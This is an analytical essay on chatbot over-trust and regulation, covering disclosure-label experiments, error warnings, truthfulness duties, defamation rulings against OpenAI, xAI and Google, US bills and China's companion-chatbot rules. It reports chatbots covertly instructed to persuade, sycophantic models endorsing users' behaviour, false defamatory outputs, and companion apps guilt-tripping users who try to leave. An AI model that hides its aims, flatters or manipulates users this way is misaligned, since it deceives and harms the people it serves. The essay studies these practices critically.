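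In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested a notice of this kind in the last week of July 2026, just before the duty took effect. Each of their 1,500 British participants talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies, and rated the policy on a 100-point scale before and after. The chatbot's instructions were to persuade with facts and evidence and not to reveal that aim. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points among participants who saw no notice, and by 13.1 points among those who saw a card with the EU's "AI-generated" label before the conversation and a banner throughout it. The experiment was large enough to rule out an effect of the notice greater than 3.7 points in either direction.

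Of the people who saw the label, 98% remembered it, so a failure to notice it does not explain this result. A more likely reason is that they already knew what it said. In every group, including the one without a label, 98% or 99% knew that they had been talking to an AI. Nearly 30% of the people who saw no label remembered seeing one. Based on these numbers, the providers of many ordinary chatbots could argue that the exception in Article 50 applies to them.

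A third group saw the same label plus the chatbot's instructions, which specified the side to argue for and the method to use, and told it to hide its purpose. This group moved by only 6.3 points. The estimated reduction held for all 60 policies. People in this group wrote slightly more messages than those who saw no notice, so the reduction did not come from people giving up early.

This is the most impressive result in this literature for any disclosure to a chatbot's users. But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cannot say which part of the card caused the effect, and learning that the chatbot had been instructed to hide something would put most people on guard. They also warn that the effect may fade as people get used to such cards, and that an operator could lie about its instructions. The experiment also measured persuasion, not over-trust. People who discounted the chatbot's arguments may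 have discounted the good ones along with the bad. That may be reasonable with a political campaign, but someone who treats a chatbot's tax advice the same way could end up worse off.

Labels on written messages have had similarly little effect. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. GPT-4o had written all of the messages, but some participants read that the author was an expert AI model, some that it was a human policy expert, and some nothing about the author. The messages shifted people's views by 9.7 points on average, and the AI label changed this by about a tenth of a point compared with no label. Nor did the label significantly change how accurate people thought the message was. This lack of effect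 may have been appropriate, since Gallegos and colleagues had corrected the factual errors by hand, and readers who trust an accurate message less because AI wrote it are judging it less well.

Other studies seem to find the opposite. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as written by an AI, and another in which people disliked vaccine messages more when the messages carried an AI label. But those participants rated the messages or their sources, whereas Gallegos and colleagues measured whether opinions changed. They point out that people's ratings of a political message do not reliably predict whether it persuades them. A label can therefore lower people's opinion of a message without making it less persuasive.

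The clearest example of this split comes from conversations about personal quarrels. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 2,610 people to discuss a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot instructed to treat whatever they had done as reasonable. Some saw no banner, while others saw "This chatbot is AI, not human", which had no detectable effect. A more explicit banner warned that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong, and a third banner added that this has been shown to damage relationships and well-being. Both explicit warnings lowered trust in the chatbot, but neither reliably made people less sure that they had been in the right, or more willing to apologise or make amends.

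The contrast is real but less sharp than the title suggests. The explicit warnings lowered trust by between 0.11 and 0.18 standard deviations, a very small effect, and lowered people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 or 0.09. The drop in that belief could easily be due to chance, but the data are also compatible with a drop of up to about 0.2, which is more than the 0.15 the team had named in advance as the smallest effect it cared about. So the explicit warnings may have helped slightly. However, nobody knew who had been at fault in these quarrels, and some participants had presumably been in the right all along.

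Reminders did not seem to do harm in this experiment, as none of the banners made people feel noticeably less understood or cared for. An earlier study by Yin, Jia and Wakslak, cited in the same paper, found that AI-written replies can help people feel heard, but that an AI label weakens this benefit. A reminder might therefore make a lonely user feel less heard without making them any better at judging the advice. Neither study establishes how repeated reminders affect people who have talked to the same companion chatbot every day for months, which is the situation the American companion laws are meant to address.

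Labels can also mislead people about unlabelled content. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) summarises research finding that warnings on disputed claims modestly reduce belief and sharing, but that when only some items carry a warning, readers find the rest more credible, even after researchers explain the policy to them. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes a similar effect with images. Labels on AI-generated images made people more sceptical of the claims beside them, true as well as false, and more receptive to false claims beside human-made images.

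Knowing that a machine is involved does matter when people are unsure. In a study by Jakesch and colleagues, described in the same review of face research, participants read Airbnb hosts' profiles that people had written. Calling a profile AI-written lowered trust in it only when participants believed they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr likewise limit their conclusion to direct conversations with a chatbot, and leave open whether labels help in a social media feed. A duty to identify AI may therefore be useful against a machine that passes for a person, or justified simply because people have a right to know, but it does little about trust in a product that everyone already recognises as a chatbot.

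### Telling people that the AI can be wrong

Disclaimers about errors at least address the right subject. Opponents of disclaimers might cite an experiment in Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues' *AI talking science*. In October 2023, 508 people in Germany read a conversation between a user and a chatbot about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Half first saw a disclaimer saying the chatbot's data sources were unknown and its answers might be of poor quality. The disclaimer had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found the information. It lowered their ratings of the chatbot's objectivity, but by less than the team had decided in advance would matter.

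Fifty-five percent of the participants failed a check on whether they had taken in what the study told them about the data sources. Excluding them did not change the results, so inattention is not the whole explanation. Greussing and colleagues suspect that the wording was too generic. A larger problem with using this result against disclaimers is that everything the chatbot told people about sunscreen was correct. The disclaimer did no harm by failing to put them off correct information, and the experiment cannot show how it would have affected someone reading an error. The participants also only read someone else's conversation and never had to act on the advice.

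Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, gave Estonian students in their last year of school eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's recommended answers, half of which were wrong. Some students first spent about four minutes reading a text on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it well. The others read only a general introduction. Students who had read the full text adopted 48.7% of the wrong answers, compared with 55.9% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But they also rejected 36.8% of the right answers, compared with 19.1%, a statistically significant difference.

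Students given the short introduction accepted right answers 25 percentage points more often than wrong ones, but for those given the full text the gap was only about 14 points. If anything, the full text may have made students more suspicious without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Payment and feedback, by contrast, did make Shaw and Nave's participants better at this.

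The experiment had only 36 students, in groups of 19 and 17, which is too few to make this a damaging finding. An experiment that small will usually miss anything short of a very large benefit, and a few unusually stubborn teenagers could account for much of the apparent harm. The title claims more than such a sample can support.

Puppart and Aru describe three earlier studies with better results. Chiang and Yin (2021) found that people relied less on an AI's mistakes after reading a short warning that it performs worse on unfamiliar data. Morrill and Noetel (2023) got a similar result with five minutes of reading, which also reduced mistaken rejections. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), explicit reminders to verify the information also made people less likely to adopt wrong answers. Puppart and Aru note that earlier experiments used simulated AI systems, which people may trust differently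 from a chatbot, so these results may not apply to chatbots. Still, they suggest that warnings about error can work.

Longer teaching looks more promising. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) ran a two-hour workshop for pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school. The pupils learned why language models produce incomplete or wrong answers, then practised improving questions and judging replies. Two days later, they and other pupils who had not attended did six science exercises with a chatbot. Each exercise came with a ready-made question to type in, but the pupils did not know that three of the questions left out information the chatbot needed.

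Pupils from the workshop used 51.5% of the poor questions unchanged, compared with 66.7% for the other pupils. When the workshop pupils used one, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, about twice as often as the others. They were also better at judging whether the replies were correct, and their final answers scored modestly higher. They used the good questions nearly as often as the other pupils did, so they did not seem to have become suspicious of everything, unlike the Estonian students, who may have.

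The evidence is limited. The school's timetable decided which classes attended, so the groups may have already differed. Only 116 pupils remained in the analysis, after 27 who had attended the workshop missed the test. The workshop also taught pupils more about noticing inadequate replies than about catching false ones, and Clerc and colleagues say that checking facts against outside sources was beyond its scope. Pupils' ratings of their own understanding of AI did not reliably predict their behaviour or performance, which is another reason to be careful with surveys. People who know more about AI may also be more overconfident. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports a study in which people who used ChatGPT generally overestimated how well they had done, and the more AI-literate among them overestimated most.

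European law doesn't require such lessons for the public. Article 4 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires companies that provide or use AI systems to do their best to ensure that their staff, and others who operate the systems for them, are sufficiently AI-literate. It began to apply in February 2025. That November, the European Commission proposed replacing it with a duty on itself and national governments to encourage such training. Neither version gives people who use chatbots at home a right to training.

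Another approach is to put the warning into the answer itself. According to *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), which reviews earlier experiments, people are less likely to rely on a wrong answer when it contains wording such as "I'm not sure, but...", although the exact phrasing matters. Adding sources led people to accept more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones, while adding explanations made them trust both more. The result for expressions of doubt fits what Steyvers and colleagues found when they matched the wording to the model's own confidence. The research on partial labels suggests a risk here too, since a wrong answer that expresses no doubt might look more reliable when other answers do.

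### Whether telling people fails

The premise that warnings do not cure over-trust is well supported for the notice legislators have chosen most often, "you are talking to an AI". Two large experiments found that such a notice made no detectable difference to a chatbot's influence. A simple explanation is that people already knew they were talking to an AI.

The premise is much weaker for measures other than that notice, partly because so few of the experiments measured over-trust. The label studies recorded shifts in opinion, feelings about a quarrel, or ratings of true information, but not how often people adopted wrong answers with and without a warning. Among the studies of warnings and lessons that did count this, the intervention failed only in the one with 36 students, and the others reported at least some benefit. Supporters of content rules can fairly reply that warnings and lessons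 do not solve the whole problem. People who read the chatbot's secret instructions still moved 6.3 points in the direction its operator wanted, and the Estonian students who had read about ChatGPT's limitations still adopted nearly half of its wrong answers.

Evidence that AI labels do not work would not be enough for a government that has to prove a restriction necessary. A court could still ask why the government had not tried requiring operators to disclose a chatbot's purpose, or requiring chatbots to show how unsure they are. The first is an ordinary disclosure rule, but the second is harder to classify, because a law that makes a chatbot say "I'm not sure" already regulates what it may assert.

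## Proposals for legal duties on what chatbots assert

Some scholars and legislators want companies to be responsible for the accuracy of what their chatbots assert, as well as for how much doubt the wording conveys. The fullest argument for this is *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) at the Oxford Internet Institute. They argue that over-trust justifies a new legal duty on every company that provides a language model.

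### From over-trust to a legal duty

Their argument has roughly six steps:

1. Developers do not make truth the overriding aim of a language model. They also train it to be helpful, and the people who rate its outputs tend to prefer confident ones.
2. People read understanding and intent into fluent language, so they believe what the model produces.
3. Companies encourage this belief in their marketing and correct it only in disclaimers that are easy to miss.
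4. The errors misinform individuals and, over the years, wear away the knowledge that a society shares.
5. Existing law covers very little of this harm.
6. Companies have little commercial reason to reduce it, so the law should make them.

As an example of the third step, Microsoft advertised Bing's chatbot as being "like having a research assistant", while its disclaimer told users to double-check the facts before making decisions. Wachter and colleagues cite a few early experiments for the second step and acknowledge that the link needs more research. Later experiments have provided some of that research, though mostly with deliberately unreliable chatbots.

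The fourth step is the weakest. The immediate harm is that somebody believes something false. The slower harms affect everybody. A model that favours the most frequent version of a story will tend to repeat the majority's history and leave out the minority's, and later models will then train on its outputs. Wachter and colleagues set aside lost money and damaged reputations, which they think existing law already addresses, and concede that nobody can yet fully account for the rest. The duty therefore rests mainly on harms that its proposers describe as hard to measure, so its necessity would be hard to prove.

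Wachter and colleagues want to reduce what they call *careless speech*. An output counts if it answers a factual question, an average user would reasonably take it as true, and it has at least one of seven faults. It may state something false, rely on a single school of thought, leave out vital context, show no sign of uncertainty, cite no sources, give references that the model has pieced together without the texts, or summarise a source wrongly. Unlike disinformation, careless speech does not require an intent to deceive.

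The definition is meant for subtle errors that only an expert would notice, but it also covers a lot of harmless output. Their examples of factual questions include the year of President Kennedy's assassination and the best way to cook a steak. A correct answer of "1963" with no source cited seems to meet the definition. Another of their examples is a biography of one of the authors in the style of a pirate, in which ChatGPT got his birthplace wrong. They accept that observers can justifiably disagree about whether a particular output is careless speech, which is reasonable for a philosophical concept but would make the definition a poor basis for a fine.

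Wachter and colleagues find that the duties to be truthful in European law mostly bind scientists, schools, archives, public bodies and certain professions. The AI Act's disclosure rule for chatbots does not cover accuracy. The revised Product Liability Directive provides compensation for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for false beliefs. The proposed AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission withdrew in 2025, would have left most victims to prove that the company was at fault, that the fault caused the output and that the output caused the damage.

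The most promising precedent that Wachter and colleagues cite is a German case. In 2011 the chairman of a food-supplement company sued Google because its search box completed his name with "fraud" and "Scientology". He lost in two lower courts, but the Federal Court of Justice found for him in 2013. The judges knew that the suggestions reflected other people's searches, but reasoned that users still expect a suggestion to have some real connection with the name. They required Google to act once it was told of a violation and to prevent similar ones, but not to screen suggestions in advance. Wachter and colleagues think courts could extend this reasoning to chatbots, though they note that the chairman won because the suggestions damaged his reputation, which most careless speech does not do.

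The proposed duty would cover both general and specialised models. Providers would have to align their models with diverse, reliable sources, report to public institutions on how they do it, and consult local people on contentious topics. The University of Oxford's summary of the proposal (2024) adds openness about training data and known limitations, and fact-checking and confidence scores built into the outputs. The EU has not adopted such a duty.

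### Certifying truthfulness

*Truthful AI* (2021), by Owain Evans and colleagues, proposes something closer to product certification. Its standard is to avoid *negligent falsehoods*, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that the AI system could feasibly have recognised as such. If a chatbot tells a driver that the deadline to appeal against a fine is 30 days and the city's website lists 14, the statement is probably negligent, though probably not if the city changed the rule an hour ago. The paper envisages institutions that would test systems before release and judge disputed statements afterwards. It recommends experimenting with such institutions first, partly because nobody knows which designs work and partly because developers must be able to build systems that meet the standard.

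This standard is narrower than one based on careless speech, because a true answer that cites no source cannot breach it. It also becomes stricter automatically as models improve, because better models can recognise more of their own errors. Governments have since set up institutes to test AI models, but these mostly test for dangers such as help with cyberattacks. Certification of truthfulness remains largely an idea in the United States and Europe.

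### Who decides what is true

The obvious objection to both proposals is that somebody would have to decide what is true, and governments have an interest in the answer. Evans and colleagues themselves warn that political interests could capture the bodies that assess truthfulness and use them for censorship and propaganda.

Wachter and colleagues reply that no single public or private body should be the arbiter of truth. Their procedural account concerns how people investigate, debate and justify claims, and does not depend on an official list of facts. This answers part of the objection. But suppose a user asks whether minimum wages reduce employment. Economists disagree, so a provider with a duty to represent the sources fairly must decide how much space each side gets. If a regulator can fine the provider for getting the balance wrong, the regulator ultimately decides what the right balance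 is. Consulting local people doesn't remove the problem, because someone must still choose whom to consult.

The objection is much weaker when a false statement concerns a particular person or company. Courts have decided for centuries whether such statements are true, one at a time and after hearing both sides. Defamation law, which covers false statements that damage a reputation, therefore offers a way to hold companies liable for some outputs without a ministry of truth. American and German courts have so far applied it very differently.

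### Walters v. OpenAI

In 2023 the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group, had filed. The output stated that the suit accused the radio host Mark Walters of defrauding the foundation and embezzling its money. The suit contained no such accusation, and Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia.

OpenAI won without a trial in May 2025. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) lists the court's three grounds. First, the output was not defamatory, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken it as a statement of actual facts. Second, as the ABA Journal reports, OpenAI had not acted with negligence or actual malice. In American law, actual malice means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly ignoring whether it is. On this point, Judge Tracie Cason gave OpenAI credit for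 its efforts to reduce such errors and for its warnings to users. Third, Walters could recover no damages.

Riehl was an unusually well-informed reader. Goldman points out in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that Riehl sat on the foundation's board, knew that chatbots invent things and had seen several of OpenAI's disclaimers. Riehl also knew that the model's information ended before the foundation filed the suit. Within 90 minutes he established that the accusation was false.

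Walters had argued that disclaimers should not be enough. Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025) quotes his brief, which compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who says, "I don't know if this is true or not, but …" The comparison is apt, because a person who spreads a damaging rumour does not usually escape liability with such a preface. But the court did not have to decide how far a disclaimer protects a company by itself, because Riehl had so many other warnings.

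If later courts apply the ruling to ordinary users, they will be assuming that people who know chatbots make mistakes will doubt the particular statement on the screen. That assumption conflicts with research on over-trust. A defender of the ruling could say that the "reasonable reader" standard sets out how people ought to read, not how they do, and that anyone who ignores a clear warning falls short of it. That reply would be fair if the careless reader were the one harmed, but in defamation the victim is someone else, who never saw the disclaimer and cannot avoid the harm by reading more carefully.

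The case also raises the worry that anyone could create a lawsuit by pressing a chatbot until it produces a falsehood, since Riehl asked for the summary repeatedly. Defamation law handles this reasonably well. A user who doesn't believe the falsehood they provoked won't think worse of the person it describes, so there is little harm to compensate.

### Two German rulings

Two German courts have declined to assume that readers discount what an AI system tells them. In August 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, replied to a user on the social network X with a list of organisations, including the campaign group Campact, that supposedly depended on state money. In LG Hamburg (2025), Hamburg's regional court ordered xAI to stop making the claim about Campact, with fines of up to €250,000 for each breach. The judges expected users to give Grok's posts special factual weight because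 the chatbot described its statements as based on facts. They held xAI responsible because it had adopted the posts as its own by presenting them on its account.

The Hamburg court treated the claim that Campact received state money as false because Campact denied it and xAI, which had the burden of supporting it, submitted nothing. The judges needed no general theory of truth to decide this. Such a decision binds one company about one statement, which makes it much less worrying than a regulator deciding what is true in general.

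The Munich judges in LG München I (2026) had to address the argument that users know better than to trust AI output. Two related publishing companies complained about AI Overviews, the summaries Google shows above its search results. When someone searched for the publisher's name with the German word for a scam, the summary began with "Yes" and described dubious business practices. It also linked the publishers with unrelated firms, a connection that none of the web pages it cited made.

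Google argued that readers could see and check the links, and knew that they should not trust AI blindly. The court answered that the chance to disprove a statement does not normally excuse the person who made it. German courts already hold newspapers responsible for a misleading front page even if the article inside corrects it, because many people read only the front page. The judges found that the overview was complete in itself and contained no hint that it might be unreliable, so readers had no reason to check. They added that the feature would lose much of its value if everybody had to open every link. This last point seems right, and it applies to many chatbots, because a company that advertises summaries as a way to save reading can hardly defend errors in them by saying that people should have read the sources.

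The publishers' case was also stronger than the autocomplete case that Wachter and colleagues had relied on. The overview was an answer in Google's own words, and Google could have compared it with the pages it summarised. The judges considered whether a duty to check should begin only after a complaint, but did not need to settle this because the publishers had complained. The search query was leading, but this did not help Google because its own autocomplete had suggested the word for a scam.

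The German courts and the Georgia court disagree less than their results suggest. Walters wanted damages, which required him to show fault. The German companies and the campaign group wanted the statements to stop, and a German court can order that without finding that anyone was careless. The Munich overview also carried no visible warning in its text, whereas Riehl had seen several. But the courts did picture different readers. The Georgia court considered one man who had every reason to be suspicious, while the Munich court considered someone glancing at a screen, which fits the research on over-trust better. Both German decisions were preliminary injunctions, and Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reported in June that Google would appeal the second.

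### New York's bills on misleading output and professional advice

Defamation law does not help a user who loses money on a wrong answer. New York's bill S 5668, as published by the New York State Senate, would stop a business that uses a chatbot in place of a human representative from disclaiming liability for materially misleading, incorrect, contradictory or harmful information that causes financial loss or other demonstrable harm. The bill excludes developers that only license their technology, so if an airline's chatbot misstated the refund rules, the airline would be responsible and the model's developer would not. A related bill, *Assembly Bill A222A* (New York State Senate, 2025), would exempt a business from liability if it corrects the information and substantially cures the harm within 30 days of hearing about it.

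Existing law may already be enough when a company's chatbot misstates the company's own policies. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger whom the airline's chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, and it needed no special statute to do so. Deciding what was true was comparatively easy in that case, because the airline had written the refund rules.

S 5668 has moved slowly. Plural Policy's *S 5668* (2025) shows that it advanced to a third reading in March 2025 but went to the Senate's Rules Committee that June. BillTrack50's *NY S05668* (2025) showed in April that the bill had been back in committee since 7 January 2026 and had not reached the Assembly.

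Other rules deal with chatbots that act like doctors or lawyers, and the mildest of these forbid only posing as a licensed professional. Since January 2026, California has barred AI systems from using titles or phrases that imply a licensed health professional is giving the advice. A chatbot can still discuss a rash, as long as it does not present itself as a doctor.

A second New York bill, S 7263, would bar chatbots from giving "substantive" responses that, coming from a person, would count as practising law or another licensed profession without a licence, according to Yolin's *New York bill would create liability for chatbot proprietors offering professional advice*. Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors* adds that users could sue proprietors for their actual losses, and that telling users the chatbot is not human would be no defence.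 Both law-firm articles describe the bill as advancing in the Senate, and Perkins Coie expects its effect to depend on how courts interpret words such as "substantive".

The worry about suppressing useful but uncertain answers is most serious for S 7263. Suppose an answer about a tenancy dispute is worth $20 to a tenant when it is right and costs her $100 when it is wrong, and the chatbot is right 95% of the time. On average she gains $14 by asking. But the company may earn only a cent from her question, and if it must pay for every wrong answer, it expects to lose an average of $5 per question. It will refuse to answer, and a tenant who cannot afford a lawyer will have to guess.

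The same arithmetic supports liability when a chatbot is bad at the task. If it were right only 70% of the time, the tenant would lose $16 on average and would be better off with a refusal. But the company has a reason to refuse whether the chatbot is good or bad at the task, because it pays for the errors and receives almost none of the benefit. It could charge more or insure itself, but a free chatbot would be hard to sustain that way. A negligence rule, under which the company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, would deter fewer of the good answers but leave some tenants uncompensated.

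### Florida's lawsuit and the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

Consumer-protection law can avoid some of these problems because it can target what a company says about its chatbot. On 1 June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, largely on this basis. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses them of deceptive and unfair trade practices. It cites advertisements in which ChatGPT helps to run a 2,000-acre farm and manage people's healthcare, and Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket." Florida alleges that the advertisements do not disclose that ChatGPT can be wrong.

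Florida's claim is close to one about calibration. The state needs a court to find that OpenAI led people to expect more reliability than they got, not to rule on every output. It still needs good evidence of how reliable ChatGPT is, and some of its evidence is weaker than it looks. For example, it cites an international study to show that around 45% of questions about world events produced errors. That study counted poor sourcing as well as false statements, and found major accuracy problems in about 20% of answers.

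Florida also cites a medical study in which two people described nearly the same symptoms of a brain haemorrhage to a chatbot. It told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. But by Florida's own account, the study also found that people using AI reached a wrong diagnosis about as often as people working alone. This supports the accusation of exaggerated advertising more than the accusation that relying on ChatGPT leaves people worse off.

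Much of Florida's complaint against OpenAI and Sam Altman concerns suicides, shootings and children's attachment to chatbots, which over-trust in chatbots' factual claims does little to explain. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), the complaint contains ten counts, including negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, and seeks penalties of up to $10,000 per violation.

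The case has so far been mainly about procedure. Dickerson (2026), in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, reported in September that a federal judge had returned it to Florida's courts. On 28 September the attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked for a temporary injunction. He argued that OpenAI cannot properly regulate its own technology, according to Walker and Lotz (2026) in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*. There appears to have been no ruling on the request by early December. Halting development would go far beyond correcting an advertisement, but it would not fix errors in the version of ChatGPT that people already use.

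The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, has similar powers over unfair or deceptive practices. CBS News reported that the FTC had confirmed in October that it was investigating Anthropic and OpenAI (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). The agency reportedly sought documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). The inquiry has not produced public charges, and the reported demands concern the companies' conduct and promises more than the accuracy of particular answers, so it is only weak evidence that the agency is moving towards a duty of accuracy.

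### Duties on testing and stated uncertainty

Supporters of a duty of accuracy can answer several of the objections by applying it to how a company builds and tests its chatbot. A law might require a provider to measure how often its chatbot gives wrong answers about tax, publish the result and make the chatbot express doubt where errors are common. Most of Wachter and colleagues' proposal takes this form, as do the pre-release tests that Evans and colleagues imagine.

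Examiners would then need agreed answers only for their test questions, and they could choose questions whose answers are in a public record. The chatbot could still give the tenant an uncertain answer, as long as it marked the answer as uncertain. It could also guess if a user pressed it to, as long as it labelled the guess. A company that had tested properly would not break the law if its chatbot occasionally said something false.

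To be useful, such a law would have to reward chatbots for separating their good answers from their bad ones. Suppose it only required that answers marked "80% sure" be right about 80% of the time. A chatbot that gets 80 of 100 tax questions right could pass by marking every answer "80% sure", and its users would not know which 20 to check. Another chatbot might mark 75 answers "96% sure", of which 72 are right, and 25 answers "32% sure", of which 8 are right. It also gets 80 right, and its stated confidence is just as accurate, but 17 of its 20 errors are among the 25 answers it marked "32% sure".

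Process duties also leave some victims without a remedy. OpenAI's work on reducing errors helped it defeat Walters's lawsuit, and better testing before release would not have removed the accusation against him. A duty to correct a specific falsehood after a complaint would fill part of this gap. The German autocomplete ruling imposed such a duty, and the New York Assembly bill would encourage corrections by sparing businesses from liability if they make them promptly. Companies can comply without predicting which of their chatbot's statements are false, but a correction cannot undo a loss that has already happened.

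Testing works less well for a question such as whether to bring back conscription, because the examiner would first have to decide which opinions the answer should include and how much space to give each.

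## Rules on emotional and human-like expression

Regulators cannot test the accuracy of a companion chatbot's claim that it "missed" its user, because there is no agreed answer or public record to check it against. Several governments have therefore begun to regulate how much affection chatbots show, how readily they agree with users, and whether they claim to be a person or to have feelings.

Chatbots that express emotion may harm even users who don't over-trust their factual claims. A woman may know that she is talking to a program, believe nothing false that it tells her, and still notice after six months that she has stopped phoning her friends. Xin Yanyan, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, gives the usual explanation in Legal Affairs Reference's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026). People argue with each other and get tired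 of each other, while a chatbot affirms its user at any hour. Xin fears that users who get used to constant affirmation become less able to question themselves.

Training AI models on people's ratings encourages them to flatter users. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had begun praising almost anything users wrote. The company said it had put too much weight on short-term feedback.

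### What studies of flattery and companionship have found

The best evidence on flattery comes from *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave 11 models people's accounts of their own behaviour. The models endorsed that behaviour about 50% more often than human advisers did, even when the account mentioned deceiving someone. The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants discussed a real quarrel with a chatbot that was either flattering or not. Those who got the flattering chatbot ended up about 25% surer that they had been in the right and about 10% less willing to make amends. They also trusted it more and were keener to use it again.

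The study measured what people said they would do after a single conversation, and some of the participants had presumably been in the right. The title's word "dependence" refers to willingness to use the chatbot again, but people can want to return to a good service without depending on it. Still, users preferred the chatbot that gave them worse advice, which explains why the market may not correct flattery by itself. Warnings may not correct it either, since the banners in the later experiment on quarrels had little effect.

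Evidence on companionship over longer periods is more mixed. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues randomly assigned 981 people to different versions of ChatGPT and different kinds of conversation for four weeks. People who chose to use it more each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, but daily use was not randomised, so lonely people may simply have used it more. In the randomised comparisons, talking about personal matters made people slightly lonelier than open-ended conversation did, but tended to make them less emotionally dependent. Keeping chatbots off personal subjects may therefore not reduce dependence.

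Other experiments found benefits. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2025) reported that a session with a companion chatbot eased loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. Both findings could be true, because a chatbot might comfort someone every evening but, over a year, take up the evenings when they would have made friends. Nobody has yet followed enough people for long enough to know how common this is.

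*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined 1,200 farewells on popular companion apps. In more than a third, the chatbot answered the goodbye with a guilt trip, a hint that the user would miss something, or a similar tactic. In experiments, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times, and the people who stayed were mostly curious or annoyed rather than enjoying themselves. This narrower finding is probably the most useful one for a lawmaker, because a regulator can describe the behaviour fairly precisely and it is hard to see what a user would lose if it stopped.

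Chinese officials mostly cite concern about young people. According to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026), a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors found that over 60% had used AI and over 20% said they wanted to chat only with AI, not with real people. A teenager might give that answer after one bad day, and the survey does not show whether AI caused the feeling. Evidence on the worst outcome, suicide after a long attachment to a chatbot, comes from individual cases such as the one behind the Garcia lawsuit in Florida. Those cases justify requiring crisis protocols, but they provide little evidence about whether ordinary affection from a chatbot harms most of the people who receive it.

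### China's measures on human-like interaction

China has gone furthest in regulating how AI systems express themselves. On 10 April 2026, five government bodies led by the Cyberspace Administration of China issued interim measures on human-like AI interaction services, which took effect on 15 July. The measures cover services that imitate a person's personality, thinking and way of communicating to give the public in China sustained emotional interaction, such as care, companionship or support. Customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research are exempt only if they involve no sustained emotional interaction. An AI maths tutor that asks a pupil every evening how she is feeling could therefore be covered. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), thinks the measures probably do not apply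 to providers based abroad.

Article 8 lists what a provider must not do, starting with the political and moral prohibitions that China applies to AI content generally. Under the rules specific to companions, a service must not encourage or glorify self-harm, verbally abuse users, coax private information out of them, or psychologically manipulate them into unreasonable decisions that damage their interests. It also must not generate content that might lead minors to imitate unsafe behavior, feel extreme emotions or form bad habits.

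The fifth item concerns flattery, and translators disagree about what it bans. Latham & Watkins translate it as a ban on excessively catering to users, inducing emotional dependency or addiction, *and* damaging their real relationships. The English version in Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026), carried on a Chinese government site, uses *or*. In City-Yuwa's full Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), the catering induces the dependence and so harms the relationships. Under the "or" reading, a chatbot breaks the rule by flattering users too much. Under the other two, a regulator would also need to identify a dependent user whose relationships had suffered, which is much harder to prove.

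Other articles add duties to act:

- **Minors.** Providers may not offer anyone under 18 a virtual partner, virtual relative or similar intimate relationship. Other companion services need a guardian's consent for children under 14. Providers must try to identify minors and switch them to a restricted mode, in which parents can receive alerts, block characters and limit spending.
- **Reminders.** Users must learn that they are dealing with AI and not a person. If the provider notices signs of excessive dependence, it must repeat this in a pop-up or something equally conspicuous.
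- **Long sessions.** After every two hours of continuous use, the service must remind the user to watch the time.
- **Leaving.** When a user asks to stop, the service must stop promptly and may not keep the conversation going to hold him.
- **Crises.** If a user shows extreme emotion, the chatbot must produce calming words and encourage him to seek help. If he is clearly at risk of suicide or self-harm, or faces a serious financial loss, the provider must step in and contact his guardian or emergency contact.

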